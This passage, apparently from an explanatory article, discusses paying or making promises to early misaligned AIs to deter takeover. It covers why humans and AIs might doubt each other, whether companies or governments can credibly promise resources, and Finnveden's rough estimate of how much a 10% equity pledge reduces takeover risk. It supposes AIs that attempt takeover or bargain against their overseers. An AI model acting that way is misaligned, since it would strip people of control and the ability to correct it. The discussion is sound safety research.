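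People have reasons for doubt too. They can check some evidence of misalignment immediately, but they may learn only much later whether an AI has kept a promise not to attempt a takeover. Redwood Research hopes that the unpaid money will give the AI a stake in a future that people control. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* calls people's side of the problem underrated. It also notes that a company may lack the authority to promise what an AI wants, such as a share of resources in the distant future.

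A government could promise more than a company and pass laws to support its promises. But a government at war routinely deceives its enemies, and its officials might regard rewarding a disloyal AI as treason. The AI would have to judge whether the next government would honour the deal after the war, when the AI's help was no longer needed.

Finnveden very roughly estimated that a company could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 0.14 percentage points by promising 10% of its equity for payments to AIs. The figure is small because the promise helps most only if AIs are misaligned, people have not already discovered the misalignment, and the offer changes at least one AI's mind.
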